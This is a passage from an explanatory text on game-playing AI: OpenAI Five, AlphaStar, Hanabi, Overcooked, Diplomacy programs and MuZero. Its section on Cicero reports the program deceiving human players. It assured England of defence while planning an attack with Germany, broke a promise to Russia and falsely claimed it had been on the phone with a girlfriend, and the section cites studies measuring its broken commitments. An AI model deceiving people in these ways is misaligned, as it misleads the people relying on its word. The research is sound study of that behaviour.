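The 10^26 figure counts every combination of a command, a set of units, a target and a delay. Many of these combinations have the same effect, so the figure exaggerates the gap between StarCraft II and the other games. Dota 2 and StarCraft II also hide information, since players see only the parts of the map near their own side's units and buildings.

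### Why random play does not find a plan

If building an aircraft and using it well takes ten correct choices in a row, and a player choosing at random gets each one right a tenth of the time, only one attempt in ten billion succeeds. Skill at another strategy can make success even less likely. In an example from Vinyals and colleagues, a program that has learned to fight with ground troops loses more often when it spends resources on aircraft it cannot yet use, so it learns to stop building them.

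A single result at the end also gives very little information about any one decision. If an action raises the chance of winning from 50% to 50.1%, detecting the difference reliably takes about two million games with the action and two million without it. In StarCraft, as Plaat notes, a decision about which units to build may show its effects only much later, when the armies meet.

OpenAI dealt with these problems mainly by giving its Dota 2 program points for progress during the game, and DeepMind mainly by training its StarCraft II program on human games.

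### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and makes it stronger by collecting gold and experience. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network, one for each hero. It played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions. Games could take up to two hours to run, and waiting for each result would have made learning very slow, so the network learned from segments of about half a minute. It used its own estimate of value in place of the rest of the game, much as in temporal-difference learning.

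The program also discounted future rewards, multiplying a reward t decisions away by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. This reduces noise, but it makes distant results count for less. With γ = 0.9993 and 7.5 decisions a second, the time horizon was about three minutes. Berner and colleagues lengthened the horizon of a skilled version to between 6 and 12 minutes, and it won more games. By the end of training they had raised it to 14 minutes, but a win 45 minutes away still had about 4% of its full weight.

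The program therefore needed rewards that came sooner, which the developers chose at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game. Every hero on the winning team received 5 points. A hero also gained 0.6 points for each 100 gold it collected and lost 1 point when it died, and the whole team gained 6 points for destroying an enemy barracks. To keep the game zero-sum, the developers subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. They also shrank all rewards except the one for winning by 40% for every ten minutes of play, because heroes become so powerful that they would otherwise earn most of their points late in the game.

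Rewarding individual heroes creates a further problem, because a hero that collects the most gold for itself may not help its team. If hero i earns ρ(i) and the team's average is m, the hero actually received

r(i) = (1 − τ) ρ(i) + τ m

where τ is a setting called team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the others earn none, so m is 2. With τ = 0 the first hero keeps all 10 points, and with τ = 1 every hero gets 2. Training began at 0.3, which gives the first hero 7.6 points and the others 0.6 each, so that each hero could learn from its own actions. The team later raised τ to 1.

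In a small experiment without these extra points, a version scored only on wins and losses learned much more slowly. To the team's surprise, it still came to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached a rating of 155, compared with about 105 for the hand-written program and 254 for the version that later beat the world champions. (On this scale, a lead of 8.3 points means winning 80% of games.) The experiment was too short to show whether the program could have reached championship level without the extra points.

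### What OpenAI Five did not have to learn

OpenAI Five did not imitate human games, but its developers simplified the task. It played with 17 of the game's 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts bought items, chose which abilities to improve, and directed the courier that delivers purchases. During training, the team randomized the purchases, partly based on what people usually buy for each hero. This was the only use of human game data.

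The small pool of heroes also let the developers choose a team by calculation. Seventeen heroes allow 4,900,896 pairings of two five-hero teams. The developers had the network estimate the chance of winning in each pairing, then used the estimates to select the best hero at each turn of the selection phase. With all 117 heroes, there would be about 2 × 10^16 pairings, far too many to evaluate one by one or to cover in training.

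### When the rules change

Unlike chess, Dota 2 changes regularly, because its developer, Valve, releases new versions with different heroes, items and maps. OpenAI also kept changing its own software during the ten months of training. Starting again after each change was impractical, so the team developed methods, which it called surgery, for altering a trained network without losing its skill.

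For example, to give the network a new input, they set all the weights on that input to zero. The network then played exactly as before and could gradually learn to use the new information through further training. When they handed the network a decision that a script had previously made, such as whether to pay for a dead hero to return at once, they introduced the change in a slowly growing share of training games. A sudden change would have filled the training games with players who misused this option, and the program would have adapted to them.

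The OpenAI Five team adapted its partly trained Dota 2 model more than twenty times so that training could continue after changes to the model or the game. One of these changes was a switch to a new version of the game eight days before the match with the world champions. Training used 770 petaflop/s-days, equivalent to a machine doing 10^15 calculations a second for 770 days.

OpenAI then trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the compute used for OpenAI Five, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Continuous surgery had therefore left OpenAI Five weaker than training from scratch would have. But Rerun used settings that the team had worked out during OpenAI Five's ten months of training, so the figures for Rerun leave out much of the work needed to produce it.

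### Matches against people

OpenAI Five lost both of its games at the world championship in August 2018. On April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. Two games is a small sample, and the match allowed far fewer heroes than the version OG had won the championship in.

From April 18 to 21, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five to see whether anyone could find a reliable way to beat it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. In 3,140 of OpenAI Five's wins, the human team gave up early, sometimes before play had properly started. Without those games, its win rate was still 99.0%. These results are stronger evidence than the match with OG that OpenAI Five had few obvious weaknesses. However, this was an easier test than the one KataGo failed, because the teams had only four days and no program to search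 for mistakes.

### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and armies, and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. Each player commands one of three races, which have different units and strategies. A game lasts about ten minutes.

AlphaStar's main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but it also learned a great deal from people. It began by imitating 971,000 recorded games from players in the top 22%, which already made it better than 84% of ranked players. During self-play, it received a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the network trained by imitation. In some games it also received rewards for following a plan from a randomly chosen recording, such as the order in which the player built the first 20 buildings and units.

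Vinyals and colleagues tested how much each use of human data contributed.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without self-play | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| With a penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| With rewards for following human plans as well | 1,540 |

The game's easiest built-in opponent rated 418 on the same scale, so the version without human data had learned very little. Starting from human play was not enough either. Self-play raised the imitation network's rating by only 84 points, and adding the penalty raised it by another 380. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) attributes this to some strategies being easier to improve than others. Training concentrates on those, and the neglected strategies then look worse than they are. The penalty kept them in use long enough to become good.

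These tests used one map, one race and a limited amount of training. They show that human games were essential at that scale, but a much longer run might have succeeded without them. Nobody seems to have tried such a run on the full game.

### The league

StarCraft II has many strategies that beat one another in cycles, so DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league of current and past programs. The league had three kinds of learner:

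- **Main agents**, one for each race, learned to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games by ordinary self-play and most of the rest against past members of the league.
- **Main exploiters** trained to beat the main agents, which exposed weaknesses for the main agents to fix.
- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that no one in the league could beat.

DeepMind regularly reset the main exploiters, and sometimes the league exploiters, to the imitation network so that they would try something different. The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players.

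Fictitious play picks past opponents with equal probability, which wastes games on opponents that the learner nearly always beats. The league instead gave each opponent a weight of

(1 − x)^p

where x is the learner's chance of beating that opponent and p sets how strongly to favour hard ones. Suppose a learner beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With p = 1, their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so it plays them in about 7%, 36% and 57% of its games.

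In the smaller tests, a league of main agents alone rated 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Plain self-play rated surprisingly high, at 1,519, but the program forgot how to beat some of its earlier versions. Its win rate against the toughest of them averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for the methods that also used past opponents. In StarCraft II the league therefore mostly made the program harder to exploit, and it added less to the rating than human data did.

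During training, the simulator also gave the network that estimated value information about both players' units, including those hidden from the player choosing the moves. In one test, a program trained this way won 82% of its games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22% for one whose value estimates used only its own side's view. AlphaStar played without this information after training.

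The full league had 12 learners, each using 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days. DeepMind then had the main agents play anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

The final version of AlphaStar played only 30 games with each race, and its opponents did not know who they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these conditions do not measure how well it would do against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had played an earlier version, said he could still spot some. The evidence that AlphaStar can withstand deliberate attempts to beat it is weaker than the evidence for OpenAI Five, which thousands of teams knowingly tried to beat.

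### The dispute over speed

A computer can give commands faster and more precisely than a person using a mouse, so a program might win at StarCraft II without better strategy. In December 2018 an early AlphaStar played Komincz and another professional, Dario Wünsch, and won all five games against each of them. Critics objected that it had more freedom to act quickly than a person and did not have to move a camera around the map. Wünsch was also not playing his usual race. An early version that used a camera then lost a game to Komincz.

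For the final version, DeepMind added a camera view and limited the program to 22 actions in any five seconds. The program averaged between 200 and 259 actions a minute, depending on the race, while its human opponents averaged between 234 and 317. Its fastest bursts were also much slower than theirs. Wünsch judged the new conditions fair, though he had joined the team by then. Action counts alone can't establish whether the conditions were fair, because every one of a computer's actions can be precise and useful.

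Another test suggests that speed was not the main source of AlphaStar's strength. Halving the limit on its action rate lowered its rating only from 1,540 to 1,536. Doubling or removing the limit lowered the rating to around 1,400, possibly because the program then spent its training perfecting small fights instead of learning a range of strategies. But the games were between programs, so they do not show how much AlphaStar's precision helped against people.

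The same question arises for OpenAI Five, which reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average. People typically take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see. The program also received all the visible information at once, while a person has to click around the screen to find some of it.

### Generals.io without the aids

OpenAI and DeepMind both needed a lot of hardware and human help, but neither could easily tell which kinds of help were unavoidable. Generals.io, the online war game that Straka and colleagues studied in 2026, is small enough to test this. Each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. Players spread across the map, collect troops from the squares they own, and win by capturing the opponent's general.

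An earlier program by two of the same researchers had reached the top 25 on the game's public ranking using imitation of expert games, extra rewards and a population of opponents. The new program used none of these, yet it beat the strongest human players after a week of self-play on four graphics chips. It also beat the older program 22–1, and its one loss was due to a dropped connection. This shows that a program can become superhuman at this game without those aids, but not that the aids did harm, because the new program also had a different network and far more experience.

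It still could not learn the full game from a random start. The two generals begin at least 17 steps apart, and random players almost never capture one. Training therefore began with the generals 2 to 6 steps apart, where lucky captures were common, so the program could get early wins without being told which moves were good. Whenever it beat a random opponent in at least 60% of test games, it moved to a greater distance, through five stages.

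The other requirement was a very fast simulator. The researchers' new simulator could play 42.8 million turns a second on a single graphics chip, about 4,900 times as many as their earlier one could on an ordinary processor. By comparison, OpenAI used between 80,000 and 172,800 processors to run Dota 2 at about half its normal speed. The new simulator was also exact. When the team replayed 10,000 recorded games, every square matched the real game after every turn.

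The team also tested whether extra rewards would have helped. They scored each position with a formula Φ, which is higher when a player has more troops and land than the opponent, and added

Φ(next position) − Φ(current position)

to the reward after each turn. Over a game, these differences cancel, leaving only the score of the starting position with its sign reversed, because Φ is zero at the end. A player who gains land and then loses it ends up with no extra points, so the best strategy stays the same. OpenAI Five's rewards did not have this guarantee. A hero kept its points for collecting gold even if it later lost the gold, for example.

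After 24 hours of training, programs with the extra rewards led those without them by about 150 Elo points. After 48 hours the lead was about 90, and in two of the four pairs of runs it had vanished. The final program trained on about ten times as much experience as these, so the team expects the advantage would shrink further. In this game at least, the extra rewards seem to have sped up learning but not to have been necessary for strong play.

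Starting the generals closer together works in Generals.io because distance is the main thing that keeps a beginner from winning, but the same approach may not work in StarCraft II. Generals.io has one kind of unit, fewer than 5,000 possible actions a turn, and a scoreboard that shows each side's total troops and land. Moving two StarCraft bases closer together would not teach a program to build aircraft, because that takes a long series of purchases and a quick attack with ground troops might win first.

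Berner and colleagues suggested that methods like theirs could master any zero-sum game between two teams if hundreds of thousands of copies of the game can run at once. The result in Generals.io fits this view, but StarCraft II is harder to reconcile with it because DeepMind still needed human data even with 16,000 simultaneous games for each learner.

### Programs written by language models

A newer approach to StarCraft is to have a language model write the program that plays. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave several models an interface to StarCraft II and an empty file, and let them experiment with the game. The finished program played without help from the model. In three attempts at the hardest setting, where the game's built-in opponent is allowed to cheat, programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, won none at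 that setting.

A language model was probably trained on text about StarCraft, so it can choose to build aircraft without first discovering them by chance. AlphaStar also started from what people already knew.

Huang and Xiao did not test these programs against people, so the results do not show that the programs are as good as AlphaStar. Built-in opponents are also weak. The strongest one that DeepMind rated, which did not cheat, scored 603 on the scale where AlphaStar's test versions reached 1,540. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) used stronger opponents in an older game, StarCraft: Brood War, and gave each model one hour to write a program. The best programs, again by GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of their games against three of the top programs written by people.

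## Games with partners: Hanabi, Overcooked and Diplomacy

So far, people have faced self-trained programs mainly as opponents. When the task is to cooperate with people, a program that plays perfectly with copies of itself can be a terrible partner.

### Driving and dividing money

A program that learned to drive on the left by training with copies of itself would crash into people who drive on the right. More training with copies cannot fix this, because the copies never collide and the program never encounters anyone who drives on the right. If a task involves ten independent choices like this, each equally likely to go either way, two separately trained programs will agree on all ten about once in 1,024 attempts.

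The minimax guarantee doesn't help in games with partners, since it covers only two players with opposed aims. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out that the equilibria in those two-player games are interchangeable, so a player can use its half of one equilibrium against an opponent who uses half of another without losing anything. Partners who mix equilibria can fail, just as two drivers heading toward each other will crash if one keeps to the left and the other to the right.

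The ultimatum game shows a different problem. Ann proposes how to divide $100 between herself and Bob, and if Bob refuses, neither gets anything. A program trained to maximise Bob's money should learn to accept $1, because $1 is more than nothing. Its copy in Ann's seat then learns to offer $1. But in experiments with people, proposers typically offer 40–50% of the money, and responders often refuse offers below about 20%. If people accept 95% of $40 offers and 5% of $1 offers (invented figures), Ann averages $57 by offering $40 and about $5 by offering $1. The self-trained proposer does badly with people because it trained with copies that maximised only money, while people also care about fairness.

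### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, each running from 1 to 5. Every card on a stack earns a point, so the best score is 25. Players see everyone's cards but their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or number in someone else's hand. A hint uses one of eight tokens, and a discard brings one back. The team loses a life when a player plays a card that does not fit, and losing three lives ends the game.

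The team has too few hints to describe every card fully, so players must infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. If someone points out a single red card at the start of the game, even a beginner will guess that it is a red 1, because there is little other reason to mention it.

Self-trained programs develop their own codes. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a program that hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard its first card. A program from a separate training run responded to the same hint by playing its second card. The team trained 12 programs with a leading self-play method, using four network designs and three random starts for each. The programs averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another.

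### Other-play

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a simple game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers because they are worth the most, but two separately trained programs then match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one both strangers can single out.

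Other-play finds this lever by scrambling the labels during training. It looks for the policy π that maximises

average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

where J is the average score of a pair of players and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. In Hanabi, the relabelling swaps colours. Each copy has its own random names for the colours in each training game, so one copy's red may be the other's blue. A code such as "a red hint means play your newest card" then stops working, and training drops it. Codes based on numbers can survive, because a 1 and a 5 have different roles in the game.

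| Training method | Score with own copy | Score with separately trained programs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra training task in which the program predicts whether its own cards are playable or safe to discard. This encourages it to rely on the literal meaning of hints. Neither change lowered the programs' scores when they played with their own copies, so self-play scores alone could not have revealed the problem.

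The team then asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with the best other-play program and one with a published self-play program. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play program and 85% with the self-play one. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 20 people played, but the other-play program did better on 15 of the 20 deals and tied on two.

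The self-play program in this test had averaged 20.99 points when paired with programs that differed from it only in their random start. It scored much lower with people, so agreement among similar programs is a poor guide to agreement with humans. An earlier hand-written program designed to play with people had also scored about 15, so other-play only roughly matched it.

Other-play removes only codes that depend on particular colours, so one of the programs still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". The method also needs people to specify which labels are interchangeable. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by training players in levels, with each level learning to play well with the one below. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but it worked when Cui and colleagues trained all the levels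 at the same time. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead has the program learn which relabellings leave its score unchanged, which also improved scores when separately trained programs played together.

### Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which has no hidden information. Two cooks share a small kitchen and have 400 time steps to deliver as many soups as they can, for 20 points each. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and pour it into a dish. In one of the five kitchens the team designed, the cooks easily bump into each other, and in another, neither can make a soup alone.

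Researchers recorded about 16 games between people for each kitchen, split the recordings into two sets, and trained a separate program to imitate the players in each set. A learning program practised with one of these imitators. The other stood in for a human during testing, so that the learner was tested with a partner it had not practised with.

Programs trained by self-play did well with copies of themselves but far worse with the stand-in. They struggled to match even the imitation program, which had not been trained to maximise the score. A program that practised with the imitation partner did much better, even though that partner was a crude model of a person and sometimes got stuck walking into the other cook. In tests with real people, the program trained with that partner beat the self-trained programs in most kitchens, but by smaller margins, and only some of the differences were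 statistically significant.

Part of the problem is that self-trained programs choose moves as if their partners will play as well as they do. This is safe in a competitive game, because an opponent's mistake can only help. In a small example by Carroll and colleagues, a program's predicted score in a competitive game is 3 points, and it gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, the predicted score is 8, but the program's move depends on its partner's best reply, and they get 1 when the partner makes a mistake. Similarly, in Overcooked, if a person near the onions goes to fetch a dish, a self-trained program may fetch one too, because under the best plan the person would turn round and pick up an onion.

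### Diplomacy without negotiation

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe before the First World War. Seven players each command a few armies and fleets and compete for 34 cities and regions called supply centres, and whoever controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Two equally strong units block each other, so an attack usually needs another unit's support, and that unit may belong to another player. Players negotiate in private before each turn, but their promises are not binding. Only one player can win, but two who cooperate can both gain at the expense of the other five.

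Researchers began with no-press Diplomacy, which bans negotiation but still lets players cooperate through their moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, with no human games or extra rewards. A player often has more than 10^20 possible sets of orders in a turn, so DORA searches among a small number of promising ones and looks for better ones by changing the orders of neighbouring units.

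In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players and won about 87% of the points, or 78% after a correction for luck. A program trained to exploit DORA beat it about 90% of the time, so its strategy was far from an equilibrium. But DORA had become superhuman without human data, which suggests that the enormous number of possible moves was not the main obstacle.

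The results were different in the seven-player game. The table shows one program's scores in games with six copies of another, where an average score is one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games.

| One player | Six other players | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
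| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play starting from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play starting from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

Each program did badly when it played alone among six copies of the other. Weakness on DORA's part can't explain this, because SearchBot should then have done well against it. Even two DORA agents trained by the same method from different random starts did not play well together. Bakhtin and colleagues think each training run reached a different equilibrium. A supporting order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so two players who want the same attack but disagree about which unit should lead it both fail.

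### Staying close to human play

A program that only imitates people is a compatible partner but usually a weaker player than the people it copies. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a compromise called piKL. It chooses the policy π that maximises

average value of π − λ × D(π, τ)

Here τ is a policy trained to imitate people, and λ sets how strongly to stay near it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π is from τ. It is the sum of π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)) over all moves a. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and grows very large if π often plays moves that people almost never choose. With the other players' policies fixed, the best policy follows the same formula as the search in the Stratego program Ataraxos, but starts from human play:

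π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(value of a / λ)

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time. A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.3. With λ = 0.1, three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Average value | Divergence | Value − 0.1 × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy people (B 10% of the time) | 0.210 | 0 | 0.210 |
| piKL (B 23% of the time) | 0.223 | 0.073 | 0.216 |
| Always play B | 0.300 | 2.303 | 0.070 |

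With λ = 1, the program plays B only 11% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 it almost always plays B. If two moves are equally good, piKL plays them in the same proportions as people do, whatever λ is. For the drivers, self-play gives no reason to prefer left or right, so a slight pull towards human behaviour is enough to decide between them.

Jacob and colleagues also found that looking ahead can make a program play more like a human. People look ahead when they choose moves, and a program that only copies their moves misses part of that process. In chess, the best imitation program predicted the moves of players rated about 1900 with 53.2% accuracy. Adding a short search that stayed close to the program's original policy raised this to 54.3%. With some settings, the program with search predicted human moves better than the original and also beat it in over 90% of games.

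### The Diplodocus tournament

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used piKL within self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. The imitation policy stayed fixed throughout training, so the program could not gradually drift away from it. AlphaStar had used a similar penalty mainly to keep useful strategies in play, while Diplodocus used it to stay compatible with people. During planning, Diplodocus models players as varying in how closely they follow typical human play. It uses a very small λ for its own moves, so it can predict other players' human habits without copying their mistakes.

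The team ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six humans and one program, all anonymous. The rankings cover the 43 participants who played at least five games and adjust for opponents' strength and starting countries.

| Player | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (stronger pull towards human play) | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked human | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
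| Diplodocus-Low (weaker pull) | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| Program trained only against imitated humans | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with.

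Starting from human games was not enough on its own. In separate games among programs, a version that began with imitation and then trained by ordinary, unrestricted self-play scored 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. The first version also became worse at predicting human moves as it trained.

### Cicero

In full Diplomacy, a program must also negotiate in ordinary language. Self-play doesn't favor English, since any code that the program's copies share works equally well. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Meta's program Cicero, which combines a planner based on piKL with a language model, a network trained to continue text. The model had 2.7 billion adjustable weights and learned first from internet text, then from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games.

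A model trained only to imitate these messages would sound like a player without having a plan. The team therefore labelled each message with the moves it implied for the sender and the recipient. To do this, they trained another network to predict moves from conversations in which players seemed to be telling the truth. The language model then learned to write a message that fitted a given pair of moves. During a game, Cicero works as follows:

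1. It predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversations, using piKL.
2. It chooses its own moves to do well against these predictions.
3. For the player it is writing to, it considers the moves that player is likely to make and picks the ones that would help Cicero most.
4. The language model writes a message that fits both sets of moves.
5. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much to an enemy.

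Cicero updates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message and plays the latest version at the end of the turn. Experts judged 93% of the model's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a model given the state of the game but not the plan.

From August to October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who were not told they were playing a program. It scored 25.8% on average, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Turns lasted only five minutes, which may have helped hide its mistakes.

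### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2023) after reading its game records. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England there, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. In another, it attacked Russia after agreeing not to. After a technical failure took Cicero offline, a player asked why it had been away, and it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

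Cicero's design explains some of this, because it ties each message to the current plan but does little to make the program keep an earlier promise when the plan changes. The North Sea case is harder to explain this way, because Cicero had arranged the attack before it reassured England. These examples show that Cicero could deceive people, but not how often it did.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often players broke commitments in 24 new games. They asked people to enter their planned moves before negotiating, then compared messages with the final moves. Cicero broke a commitment to a human in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people broke commitments to each other in 1.5% of theirs. The detection software was unreliable. Only about half of the cases it flagged were real, and it missed broken alliances that did not involve a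 specific move. The evidence suggests that Cicero was fairly honest by the standards of Diplomacy players, but clearly capable of betrayal.

People still trusted it less than they trusted other humans. They suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from humans, though they knew some players were programs. Its suggestions changed people's plans 10.9% of the time, about half as often as suggestions from humans (21.1%).

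Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. But it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. In another 180 games between copies of Cicero, some copies could send messages and others could not. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while the most useful kind of messages added only 0.2, which may have been chance. Cicero's strength apparently came mostly from its tactics.

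More recent language models learn English and human habits from their general training. *DipLLM* (2025) adapted one to no-press Diplomacy and reported stronger play than Cicero with 1.5% as much training data. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had general-purpose models play and negotiate without game-specific training. Both papers tested programs against other programs, so they do not show how well these models work with people.

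### What human data is still needed for

DORA's two-player results show that a program can learn the tactics of Diplomacy without human games. But it cannot learn which conventions people follow, what mistakes they make or what they want besides points by playing copies of itself.

In small games, varied practice partners may replace some of this information. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained a program with partners that followed deliberately different conventions, then tested it with 25 people in one Overcooked kitchen. That program was the only one of four to beat the average score of people paired with an expert human partner, though the result was barely statistically significant. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), a program that works out its partner's strategy during play outscored two earlier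 methods in a study with 119 people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang and Liang, 2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners, and its program worked better with people than the other methods tested.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that a program that had practised with varied, imperfect partners still generally scored lower in tests with 40 people than with other programs. The researchers attribute this to differences in how well the participants knew the game.

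Varied partners also help only if they vary in the right ways. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. A program trained with many skilled partners kept adding onions, which made the soup worthless, because all those partners had been trained to maximise the score. The researchers added partners with other preferences, but somebody had to think of those preferences first.

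Programs can model people more directly when good recordings of human games exist. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies piKL to human games of Hanabi to imitate players of different skill levels, then uses reinforcement learning to train a partner for them. The program can practice as much as it needs in the simulator, with partners that play similarly to people because they are based on the recordings.

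## Learning the rules instead of being given them

All the programs described so far practised in a simulator that people had written, and AlphaZero also used the rules of the game to look ahead. Few tasks outside games come with such a simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind program that looks ahead using a world model, which is a learned network that predicts what follows an action. *Nature* published the work in December 2020.

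### One imagined move

MuZero consists of three networks that train together.

- The **representation network** h turns recent observations, such as the last eight board positions in Go, into a block of numbers called the hidden state: s = h(observations).
- The **dynamics network** g takes a hidden state and a move, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: (r, s′) = g(s, a).
- The **prediction network** f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position: (p, v) = f(s).

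Take the small search from the section on AlphaGo Zero, where move A captures a stone but allows a strong reply and move B strengthens a weak group. MuZero would search it as follows, with the same invented numbers:

1. The representation network turns the board into a hidden state s0, which in Go has 256 numbers for each point of the board. From s0, the prediction network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2.
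2. The search tries A. The dynamics network combines s0 with A to produce s1, and the prediction network gives s1 a value of +0.2 along with probabilities for the opponent's replies.
3. The search tries A again, followed by the strong reply. The dynamics network combines s1 with the reply to produce s2, which the prediction network values at −0.6.
4. The average for A falls to −0.2, and the search turns to B.

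When AlphaGo Zero's search tries a move, a simulator places the stone, removes any captured stones and passes the new board to the network. MuZero searches without working out what the board would look like. Its search is otherwise much like AlphaZero's, but because video game scores can be any size, it rescales values to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest found so far in the search.

### Training on what matters for the choice

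Many earlier programs with learned models tried to predict the next image on the screen, so they used much of their capacity on details that had no effect on the score. MuZero learns to predict only the reward, the value and the policy.

For each training example, MuZero takes a position from a stored game and the next five moves that the players actually made. It applies the representation network once and the dynamics network five times, once for each move. The loss adds up the errors at the starting position and after each move:

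l = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖^2, summed over k = 0 to 5

The policy target is the same as in AlphaGo Zero, and so is the value target in board games. Board games have no reward to predict before the end. In video games, the reward is the points scored, and the value target combines the next ten rewards with a later value estimate, much as in temporal-difference learning.

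Suppose a player in a stored game chose move A, faced a strong reply, and lost. Training lowers the value predicted from s2, the hidden state after both moves. The correction passes back through both uses of the dynamics network, so the network also learns to preserve the information that helps predict the loss. The hidden state can leave out details that don't affect the score, such as a cloud drifting across the background of a video game.

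### Results in board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go when both programs used 800 look-aheads per move. In Go, MuZero also used less computation to make a prediction from each new position, with 16 blocks of layers instead of AlphaZero's 20.

The team also trained MuZero separately on each of 57 games for the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s. In the table below, 0% is the score from random play and 100% is a human tester's score. The other programs in the table learned without a model.

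| Program | Frames of experience per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ape-X | 22.8 billion | 434% | 1,696% |
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
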